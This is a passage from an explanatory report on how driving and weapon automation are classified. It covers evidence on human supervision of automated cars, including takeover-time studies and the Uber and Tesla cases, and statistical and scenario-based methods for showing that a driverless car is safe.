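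Several critics have proposed replacements for the J3016 levels. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, prefers categories based on what the person in the car is responsible for, with a separate category for road testing. This would distinguish a prototype with a test driver from the finished driverless product, which J3016 puts at the same level. In 2023 the heads of Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, suggested plain descriptions: eyes-on and hands-on, eyes-on and hands-off, eyes-off, and no driver. A buyer might be told, for example, that a car is eyes-off on motorways. These descriptions are a clear improvement for drivers, although "eyes-off" leaves unclear whether they may fall asleep. The old labels remained in use, even at Mobileye. Kim and colleagues reproduce its 2024 promotional material as an example of "L2+".

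BASt now uses three words with the public: assisted, automated and autonomous. Kim and colleagues would go further, describing the machine's abilities, its operating domain and the person's duties separately for experts and offering everyone else a few simple modes. They accept that a clearly better scheme is hard to produce, and their own article illustrates the difficulty by giving lane-keeping assistance as an example of Level 1. SAE leaves that feature out of its levels because it only nudges the car now and then, and counts steering assistance as Level 1 only if it is continuous.

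### How SAE has answered

In her SAE International interview, Wendling called J3016 a convention that "could be other than it is" but said it was at least comprehensive and coherent, and she pointed out that its critics were using its vocabulary to argue against it. She rejected the label "Level 2-Plus", saying "There are no in-betweens!" In her view, either the person must watch or the machine does all the watching, and a system that drives by itself except when it makes a mistake needs a person to watch it. She expected that a company passing off a Level 2 system as Level 3 would face serious liability and that its competitors would expose it.

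She is right that a fractional level would obscure what a driver most needs to know. Her confidence in the market is harder to share, because "Level 2+" hints at Level 3 without quite claiming it, and competitors who use the same hint have little reason to complain.

Wendling's other defence was that J3016 is an engineering document, "not really aimed at the general public". But its stated principles include being "useful across disciplines, including engineering, law, media, and public discourse", and SAE publishes a coloured chart of the levels for lay readers. She said the committee had tried and failed to illustrate the hardest part, the difference between noticing some hazards and noticing all of them. That difference separates Level 2 from Level 3, so the chart is weakest on the distinction drivers most need explained.

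SAE published a longer defence of J3016 for its tenth anniversary. In *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, Eley, King and colleagues (2024) argue that the document should be judged by how it helped the field to learn. They say it first gave engineers a common vocabulary for the technology, then added the human roles, and later covered fleets and remote assistance centres. They also acknowledge that hybrid forms of automation have been hard to fit into it. The revisions support this account, which is a good reason for engineers to keep J3016 but doesn't do much to help people reading an advertisement.

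### The Pentagon's three classes

The weapon classes have a different standing because they come from a Pentagon directive, which binds the US armed forces and defence agencies, though it is not a law. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), also known as Directive 3000.09, set out three classes. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that version and kept the classes.

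A semi-autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It can still find and track possible targets, rank those the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer itself to the target.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

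An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also needs no further input, but it is designed to let operators step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The 2012 text called this class "human-supervised".

The most useful change in 2023 was a definition of "specific target group", which includes a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. Under the older wording, someone could have argued that a missile programmed to search for one model of tank was semi-autonomous, because the officer who programmed it had already selected the targets. The classes may change again, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*.

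The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the classes depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, not on how advanced the weapon is. It uses the familiar terms "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for operator-supervised weapons and "out of the loop" for the rest.

### A missile, a gun and a loitering munition

The directive does not name particular weapons, so the classifications below apply its definitions to some familiar ones.

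A soldier with a Javelin anti-tank missile locks it onto a tank, fires and takes cover while the missile steers itself. The missile is semi-autonomous because the soldier chose the tank. Some other missiles find their target only after launch. The Department of Defense still counts these as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will see only the chosen target when it switches on. Their classification therefore depends on timing, aim and good intelligence about what else is nearby, none of which is part of the missile. The department's directive does not cover missiles that an operator guides by hand, for example by holding a laser on the target.

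Phalanx, the radar-guided gun that many warships carry as a last defence against missiles, can detect, track and fire by itself while sailors watch. In that mode it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The crew can also set it to fire only on their order, but the Pentagon still treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous when deciding how to approve it. Guns that defend crewed ships in this way are exempt from the senior review. When a missile is a few seconds away, the sailors may have too little time for their supervision to make much difference.

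A loitering munition circles over an area before diving onto a target, and it can belong to any of the three classes. If an operator watches its video and picks out a vehicle, it is semi-autonomous. If it searches for anything that matches a stored description and attacks unless the operator calls it off, it is operator-supervised. If the operator can't call it off, it is autonomous. The usual example of an autonomous one is Israel's Harpy, which patrols for enemy radars and dives on one when it detects the signal. A manufacturer could sell much the same airframe in all three forms, so a buyer or an inspector can't tell the class from the hardware.

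### Driving a car and choosing a target

SAE classifies vehicles by who performs the driving task and who takes over when something goes wrong, while the Pentagon classifies weapons by who selects and engages the target. Under the Pentagon's definition, a drone that takes off, avoids storms, navigates and lands without help is semi-autonomous if its operator picks every target, and a fixed gun may be autonomous if it selects and engages targets on its own.

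Both schemes rely on intentions, which are difficult to inspect. An SAE level depends on what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, and the Pentagon's semi-autonomous class depends on what a weapon "is intended to" engage. Neither label specifies where the machine will operate. Phalanx is in the same class on the open ocean as beside a busy airport, where it is far more likely to hit an unintended target. The Pentagon's testing requirements do take into account the place and duration of an engagement.

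The Pentagon's experience also suggests that dropping the numbers would not end the arguments over cars. The Pentagon has never numbered its classes of weapons, yet diplomats still have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the American definitions need updating.

The schemes differ most over a machine that acts while a person watches and can stop it. SAE calls this driver support in a car and places it in the lower half of its scale, partly because the driver still does some of the work. The Pentagon calls it autonomous in a weapon. There is good reason for the stricter label, because an operator cannot take back a shot, while a driver who notices a mistake in time can usually steer back into the lane.

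## What happens when people supervise automation, 2013 to 2026

Psychologists had doubts about having people monitor machines decades before anyone sold a car that depended on it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers who consider human operators unreliable automate what they can and leave people the rest, along with the job of checking that the machine is working. John Hawley later criticised the same habit in the Patriot missile system.

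An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level in a few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent months watching a machine may perform like a novice when it fails. The process is also likely to be harder to control at that point than in normal running, because something has gone wrong with it. Operators of manually run plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to step in quickly has no time to do this.

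Bainbridge, citing vigilance research from 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person can watch a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to check those decisions. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may require the most spending on training.

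This argument rests on existing research, not an experiment, and car drivers differ from plant operators. Most drivers still drive by hand for part of each trip, so their skills should fade more slowly. But they have had no training in supervision, and they may have seconds to act where a plant operator has minutes. Bainbridge thought that failures developing within seconds needed a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build a plant without one if the consequences of failure were unacceptable. A Level 2 car does not meet that standard, because its driver may have to act without warning.

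### From takeover request to steady steering

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the takeover request, or from the appearance of a hazard, to the moment the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Drivers take longer than that to drive well again. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, measured how much longer in a simulator at the University of Leeds. The simulator had a full car cab inside a projection dome. The car drove itself along a motorway at up to 70 mph. On one drive, the automation switched off after every six minutes of use, whatever the driver was doing. On another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the middle of the road for ten seconds.

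On both drives, people made few steering corrections for about ten seconds after the automation switched off, then made a burst of them. Their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. At 70 mph, a car covers about 1.25 kilometres in 40 seconds. The timings come from ordinary motorway driving with no emergency.

Drivers had better control after the regular switch-offs, and Merat and colleagues concluded that it helps to expect a handover. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because on the other drive people had always just been looking away when they were given control, so distraction could explain the difference equally well. It is also unclear why the article reports results for 37 people when 46 completed the study and 12 had missing data.

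Most takeover experiments present the driver with an emergency. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied non-urgent handovers, such as a planned exit from a motorway. In a simulator, 26 drivers either read a newspaper or watched the system, and received takeover requests at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, according to *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), a summary from the researchers' own institution, the University of Southampton. Those who had been reading were slower, and their times varied more.

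The longest time, 25.7 seconds, may overstate how long that driver needed, because there was no danger ahead and no reason to hurry. But the requests came so often that everyone must have been expecting them, which probably made people faster than a driver who has been reading for an hour. The same laboratory later repeated the watching condition on public roads in a Tesla Model S, and the pattern of takeover times correlated closely with the simulator results.

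*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, yielding 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, and the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

Comparing conditions within the same experiments, they found these differences in average takeover time:

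| Condition | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the system reaches its limit | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of staying alert | 1.19 s slower |
| Audible request, instead of a visual one only | 1.41 s faster |
| Second takeover, instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for audible requests each come from five or fewer experiments. Age made no consistent difference, even between people in their twenties and people around 70.

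Drivers with more time available use it to check their mirrors and adjust their seating position, which is good for safety but suggests that these experiments measure willingness to hurry as well as ability. The effect of practice is more worrying. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people were tested in more than one condition, so many of the times come from drivers who had just practised, whereas a car owner might receive the first urgent request after months of uneventful use. Only five of the studies took place in a real car.

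### Why the average is the wrong design figure

A car that gave every driver 2.72 seconds to take over would not give many of them enough time. Most people respond fairly quickly, but a few take much longer, and Zhang and colleagues say that collision risk depends on these outliers rather than on the mean. They add that an accident may involve an extreme outlier, such as a driver who is asleep. Their averages also leave out participants who never reacted. They therefore declined to recommend a safe time budget, the time between the takeover request and the point at which the system reaches its limit.

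What a designer needs is a time budget *B* that satisfies

P(takeover time > *B*) ≤ the acceptable share of late takeovers

An experiment listed in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, illustrates how much this differs from using the average. Young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve that often fits human response times, the results would be roughly as follows.

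| Time budget | Drivers who have not yet taken over |
|---|---|
| 3.6 s (the average) | 41 per cent |
| 7 s | 5 per cent |
| 10 s | 0.8 per cent |
| 13.8 s | 0.1 per cent |

Researchers often give drivers seven seconds to take over, and the United Nations lane-keeping rule requires at least ten before the car begins to stop itself. At 0.8 per cent, about 8,000 drivers would still be late in a million takeover requests. The true number could be higher, because the curve is an assumption, no experiment of ordinary size can confirm its far end, and it leaves out drivers who have fallen asleep.

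Drivers can take over quickly but still drive badly. In some of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers responded fast but braked or steered severely. In the University of Southampton summary, Eriksson similarly warned that a lead time of about seven seconds, taken from studies of emergencies, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly in a routine handover, when there is no danger.

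Liang and colleagues found recommended time budgets of between 5 and 15 seconds in the literature and concluded that no fixed figure suits every driver and situation. They propose that the car should predict how long this particular driver will need and add a buffer:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

A very long time budget also has drawbacks, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may treat an early takeover request as a false alarm. One analysis of earlier experiments put the average takeover time at 2.65 seconds and the average buffer at 6.00 seconds, and suggested that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. This is weak support for a design rule because it averages recommendations from researchers who judged success by different criteria. An adaptive budget would be harder to certify than a fixed one, because certifiers would have to test its predictions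 on many kinds of driver, including tired ones.

### Drivers who saw the hazard and hit it

The takeover experiments mostly involved people who had been doing something else. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars reported a series of test-track experiments with drivers who were supervising as instructed. The drivers supervised a highly reliable car for about 30 minutes while it followed another vehicle. That vehicle then changed lanes, revealing either a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automation did not avoid.

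Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits and their responsibility to supervise. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it. A reasonable decision not to make an emergency stop could explain hitting a rubbish bag, but not hitting a car.

Victor and colleagues attributed the crashes to some drivers seeing the obstacle but expecting the car to handle it, as it had handled everything else for half an hour. If this explanation is right, a camera can verify that a driver is looking at a hazard but not that the driver understands the need to act. The United Nations rule for Level 2 systems also relies on checking drivers' hands and eyes. These checks are still useful because a driver who isn't looking can't respond to an obstacle, but passing them is not evidence that a driver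 will intervene.

The experiment was deliberately hard, with one sudden obstacle after the system had performed perfectly for a long time. We cannot infer from it how often drivers on public roads would make the same mistake. A less capable system that needed correcting every few minutes might have kept the participants readier to act.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

That possibility is part of a wider dispute in human factors research. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. More automation improved performance and reduced workload as long as the automation worked. When it failed, people who had been using more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

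The damage seemed to appear mainly when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do, a boundary in the four-function model described earlier. A system that only points out a hazard keeps the person thinking about the problem, because they still have to decide how to respond. On this account, Level 2 driving crosses that boundary because the car decides how to steer and brake from moment to moment.

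Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested the idea with licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. They did not find the predicted trade-off and questioned whether results from simplified laboratory tasks apply to complex workplaces. Onnasch and her colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested the effect.

Both sides may be right about the people they studied. Nuclear operators work in crews, follow written procedures and train regularly for failures, which could protect them. Laboratory participants typically work alone on an unfamiliar system after brief instruction. Someone who has just bought a car with a motorway assistant is more like them than like a nuclear operator, so the laboratory results seem the better guide for driving, although they do not show how large the effect would be on a road.

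### Google's volunteers

Google, which had begun developing automated cars in 2009, ran a trial with its own employees from late 2012. Volunteers used a modified Lexus for the motorway part of their commute. Google told them the technology was at an early stage and that they must watch the road all the time. They signed a promise to do so and knew a camera was filming them.

According to Google, one volunteer testing its supervised driving system turned round at 65 mph to look for a laptop on the back seat to charge a phone. Google executives later described others who put on make-up or fell asleep. The company concluded that people trust such a system very quickly once they see it work. It stopped developing the supervised product and decided to build cars that would not need a driver, a project that became Waymo.

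This account comes from the company that ran the trial, which told it partly to explain its strategy and never published a rate of inattention. But the volunteers had good reason to behave well because their employer was watching, so ordinary customers would probably take less care.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

The ride-hailing company Uber was also testing automated cars, with an employee at the wheel to step in. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of its modified Volvos killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

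| Time relative to impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s before | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s before | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects her, and the software classifies her as an unknown object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s before | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s before | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 s before | The software recognises that a collision is likely, but a built-in delay holds back braking |
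| 0.2 s before | The delay ends, the car begins to slow and an alarm sounds |
| 0.02 s before | The operator takes the wheel |
| 0.7 s after | The operator brakes |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph and was roughly 110 metres from the pedestrian when its radar detected her. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. The software's designers had not accounted for people crossing the road outside marked crossings. Uber had built in the one-second delay to prevent needless hard braking when the software was mistaken, and relied on the operator to handle real emergencies during that second. Volvo's emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system drove.

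The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. It gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and named Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also found Arizona's oversight insufficient. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

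Some months before the crash, Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the footage. The operator's distraction was her own fault, but Bainbridge's argument suggests that anyone doing that job alone at night on a familiar route would eventually stop watching. Like the Patriot crews in 2003, she was supposed to be the safeguard for a system that warned her too late for her to act.

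### Tesla's Autopilot

The largest body of road evidence concerns Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot or adaptive cruise control had crashed at 11 scenes where emergency vehicles were present. For years, Autopilot checked that drivers were attentive mainly by detecting a slight turning force on the steering wheel. Tesla later used the cabin camera as well.

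In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars in the United States, nearly all those it had sold there with Autopilot. It did not accept NHTSA's analysis but agreed to send a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on the driver. After the update, the car could suspend a driver's use of automated steering for repeated inattention.

NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 reported crashes. In dozens of them, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for five seconds or more. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes, with 14 deaths, in which foreseeable misuse of the system apparently contributed. It mainly criticized Tesla for combining weak driver monitoring with a system that people could use in a wide range of conditions, including on roads it was not designed for.

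These figures show that inattention was a predictable result of Autopilot's design, and US law lets NHTSA treat foreseeable misuse as a safety defect. The figures do not establish that Autopilot is more dangerous than driving by hand, because NHTSA had no matching count of miles driven and crashes avoided.

When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another to find out whether the recall had worked. The agency cited 20 crashes in cars that had the update and noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. That inquiry was still open in late 2025. NHTSA then began a separate investigation of Tesla's more ambitious Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), after reports of cars running red lights and entering the wrong lane.

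### The case for monitored supervision

Evidence that partial automation prevents crashes is thin. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reported in 2024 that it had found little sign of such a benefit. It is still reasonable to argue that supervision can be imperfect, since ordinary drivers also get distracted. A driver who misses some of the machine's mistakes could still crash less often than without it, if the machine prevents more of the driver's own mistakes.

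There is better evidence that monitoring changes what drivers do. In the Leeds experiment, about half the drivers had learned by the third switch-off that watching the road kept the automation running. Merat and colleagues found only one driver who triggered all nine possible switch-offs. In another IIHS study from 2024, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and received 3,858 attention warnings. They usually responded within about three seconds, often by nudging the wheel. Nudging the wheel ends the warning, but the driver may be using a phone again a moment later.

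Newer systems could estimate whether a driver is ready to take over, instead of only checking for signs that the driver is present. In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues rate steering and pedal sensors as widely validated for predicting takeover time. They consider cameras that track the driver's gaze a strong but emerging method, sensitive to poor light or a blocked view. Heart-rate monitors and similar devices, which might reveal something about the driver's mental state, are also at an early stage and pick up interference from movement. Victor's results suggest that the problem lies in whether the driver expects to have to act, so research on measuring attention is furthest behind in the area that matters most to that problem.

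Supervision is easier to enforce when it is somebody's job. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two employees in each car, monitored them in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking on. An employer can also train its operators, limit their hours and remove those who stop watching, but a car maker can't do this with its customers. Two paid supervisors in every car would make a commercial taxi service far too expensive, however, and the companies developing robotaxis were working towards cars with no supervisor on board.

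## What evidence shows that a machine drives safely, since 2016

A company that wants to remove the supervisor has to convince someone that the car is safe without one. The obvious evidence is a long record of driving without serious crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American policy research organisation, calculated how long that record would have to be. Their benchmark was human drivers in the United States, where 1.09 people died in crashes per 100 million miles driven in 2013.

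### Counting miles without a death

Suppose a car has the same small probability *F* of a fatal failure in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. Its chance of covering *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that a car's rate is no worse than *F*, a tester needs a distance so long that a car with that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it without a death:

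(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3 / *F*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At the human rate, *n* is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, noted that 10,000 cars could cover it in six weeks, but a company with that many cars on the road has already released its product.

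Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail the test of driving 275 million miles without a death. It would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22 per cent chance of finishing with none.

Less serious events are more common, so estimating their rate takes fewer miles of driving. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results at 95 per cent confidence, with the human rate per 100 million miles in brackets.

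| What the tester wants to show | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 per cent better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

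The last row needs so many miles because the tester has to distinguish a modest improvement from luck. If *h* is the human rate and *c* is the car's, the distance is

*n* = *c* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*h* − *c*))²

where 1.645 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence and 0.842 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 124 deaths and the better car about 99. A count of 99 typically varies by about 10 (its square root) through chance alone, so a gap of 25 is just large enough to be convincing. For a 5 per cent improvement the gap between the rates is a quarter of the size, and because it enters the formula as a square, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock call this "almost ludicrous".

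They considered even these figures optimistic, partly because the safety record of human drivers changes over time. The American death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, and that regulators should expect to revise their rules as evidence came in. The calculation does not address what mileage can show after release, and driverless taxi fleets have since driven enough miles for their less severe crashes to be compared with those of human drivers.

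### What a software update does to the record

All of this assumes that the car stays the same, but developers change its software throughout testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version that drove them, which would mean restarting the count after every update.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, sought a less wasteful method, which starts with how confident an assessor is in the car's safety before any road testing. That confidence might come from a simple backup system that can stop the car safely and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. If this makes the assessor 90 per cent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, the method assumes the worst about the other 10 per cent,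 which here means a car only just less safe than human drivers.

An assessor who starts with 90 per cent confidence in the car gives it odds of 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. A car with the same fatality rate as human drivers has a 47 per cent chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, so a clean record over that distance slightly more than doubles the odds, to just over 19 to 1. An assessor who starts with only 10 per cent confidence needs 476 million miles without a death, far more than Kalra and Paddock's figure.

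Suppose the company updates the software after those 69 million miles. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further driving. One who is 99 per cent sure needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and one who is 80 per cent sure needs about 170 million. That is more than the original 69 million because the assessor's strong initial confidence was in the old version, and the assessor believes only that the new one is probably no worse.

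The answer therefore depends heavily on a confidence that did not come from the road miles. Ninety-nine per cent confidence is hard to justify for a retrained neural network, because training that fixes one kind of mistake can introduce another. Zhao and colleagues accept that more research is needed on how to support such strong beliefs.

### California's disengagement counts

Deaths are too rare to measure a test fleet's safety, so journalists and investors turned to disengagements, which are more common. California has required companies testing automated cars to report them since 2014. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the automated mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take over.

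Insurance Journal's *Why Safety Numbers on Driverless Cars Don’t Add Up* (2018) notes that companies had considerable freedom in deciding which events to report as disengagements. Test drivers also take over whenever they are worried, and often nothing would have gone wrong if they hadn't, according to *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*. For 2019, Waymo reported 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or one every 13,200 miles, and Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, reported 0.082, or one every 12,200 miles (Automotive World, *Beyond disengagements and miles*). Differences in reporting practices or in the streets driven could easily account for the gap.

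Cruise's record had already shown that disengagement counts might have little to do with crashes. Consumer Watchdog, an American campaign group, compared two sets of California records from 2017 and found that Cruise had driven 26 per cent of the state's automated test miles but had been involved in 21 of the 27 crashes. In September and October, Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements. The company attributed the crashes partly to testing almost entirely in San Francisco, where the roads are harder. That is a fair point, but ranking companies by disengagements also penalises them for choosing harder roads.

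A falling disengagement count may even be a bad sign. Zhao and colleagues point out that test drivers, like other supervisors, tend to notice less as the car improves, so some dangerous situations pass without a disengagement. Publishing the count also gives companies a reason to discourage takeovers, even though safe testing depends on them. If the latest update made the car worse, a long downward trend will not show it until failures begin.

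The individual reports have more value than the totals. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) uses them to classify what goes wrong. Detail also matters in statistical assessments. Salako and Muhammad's *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) shows that when records do not separate false alarms from missed hazards, even an assessor who is trying to be cautious can dangerously overestimate the software's reliability.

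California has now dropped disengagement reporting. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The replacement rules, announced in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), require data on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, among other things. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) gives the proposed threshold for hard braking as deceleration above 5 m/s² for at least half a second, with a loss of at least 3 m/s, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more. This is an improvement because anyone can check the threshold against a car's data. Hard braking still needs interpretation, since it is the right response when a child is in the way.

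The same rules require 50,000 miles of testing in a light vehicle at each phase, first with a safety driver and then without one, before a company can move on. A fleet that crashed as often as human drivers do would have about a one in ten chance of a reported crash in that distance. The requirement ensures some experience on the road, but evidence of safety has to come from other sources.

### From an operating domain to a set of tests

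Most miles of ordinary motorway driving are uneventful, so in scenario-based testing engineers skip them and test the situations in which a car could go wrong. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, argue that testing by distance becomes infeasible from Level 3 upwards. They also warn that scenario-based testing is a chain of steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

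The developer starts by describing the operating domain, for example motorways with a central barrier, in daylight and light rain, at up to 110 km/h. Anything the description leaves out will probably be missing from the tests. If it does not mention roadworks, nobody is likely to test what the car does when cones replace the painted lines.

Engineers next derive scenarios from that domain, using crash records, recorded traffic and systematic analysis. ISO 34502, an international standard that grew out of work by Japanese car makers, bases its scenarios on things that can disturb the car's perception, planning or control, as *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) explains. For disturbances from other traffic on a motorway, the standard combines three kinds of road section (main carriageway, merge and exit), two manoeuvres by the automated car (keeping or changing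 lane) and four by another vehicle (cutting in, cutting out, speeding up or slowing down), which gives 24 scenarios. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) counts another eight for motorcycles.

To turn a scenario such as "another car cuts in" into tests, engineers describe it with numbers and vary them. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) reduces a cut-in to the gap between the cars, up to 90 metres, and the rate at which the gap changes, from closing at 20 m/s to opening at 10 m/s. Steps of one metre and one metre per second give 2,790 tests. Adding four more parameters with ten values each, such as road grip or the width of the other vehicle, would raise the total to nearly 28 million.

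If engineers also know how often each version occurs in real traffic, they can estimate a crash rate:

crash rate per cut-in = sum over all versions of (how often it occurs × whether the car crashes)

Choosing versions of a scenario at random in proportion to real traffic would waste most of the runs, because versions that end in a crash almost never occur. *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024) describes this problem. The usual remedy is to test the dangerous versions more often than they occur, then give them less weight when calculating the crash rate. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo doesn't weight the scenarios in its library, because it uses them not to estimate a rate but to check that the car can respond competently to the kinds of conflict it might meet.

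Engineers do most test runs in simulation, then repeat a selection on a test track with real brakes, real sensors and a soft dummy car. Driving on public roads comes last. It covers far fewer dangerous situations, but it is the only stage that can reveal a scenario nobody thought of. Uber's designers had not allowed for people crossing away from marked crossings, and repeating their existing scenarios would not have revealed that omission.

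### A cut-in, worked through

An automated car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when a slower car moves into its lane. Assume that the slower car holds its speed, that the automated car takes 0.5 seconds to begin braking, and that it then brakes steadily. It avoids a collision if

gap > closing speed × delay + closing speed² / (2 × braking)

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios* takes 8 m/s² as the hardest braking that tyre grip allows, but assumes braking at 4.5 m/s² when judging whether a car could have avoided a collision.

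| Closing speed | Gap needed, braking at 4.5 m/s² | Gap needed, braking at 8 m/s² | Result at a 15 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5.3 m | 4.1 m | Avoids with gentler braking |
| 10 m/s | 16.1 m | 11.3 m | Avoids only with harder braking |
| 15 m/s | 32.5 m | 21.6 m | Collides either way |

The middle row is the most useful to test. At a 15-metre gap, the car has to brake at 5 m/s² or more. If rain on a sensor adds another half second to the delay, the car hits the other car at about 4.5 m/s (16 km/h) even when braking at the limit of grip. An engineer would therefore concentrate the tests around this boundary and vary the conditions that might affect the delay.

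In the bottom row, someone has to decide whether the collision counts against the car. Under the United Nations lane-keeping rule, this depends on whether the collision was reasonably foreseeable and preventable. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes judging foreseeability from recorded traffic, by finding the range of gaps and speeds that occur often enough to plan for. To judge preventability, it estimates how well a skilled and attentive human driver would have avoided the collision. The study leaves open how rare a situation must be to count as unforeseeable, which remains a matter of judgement.

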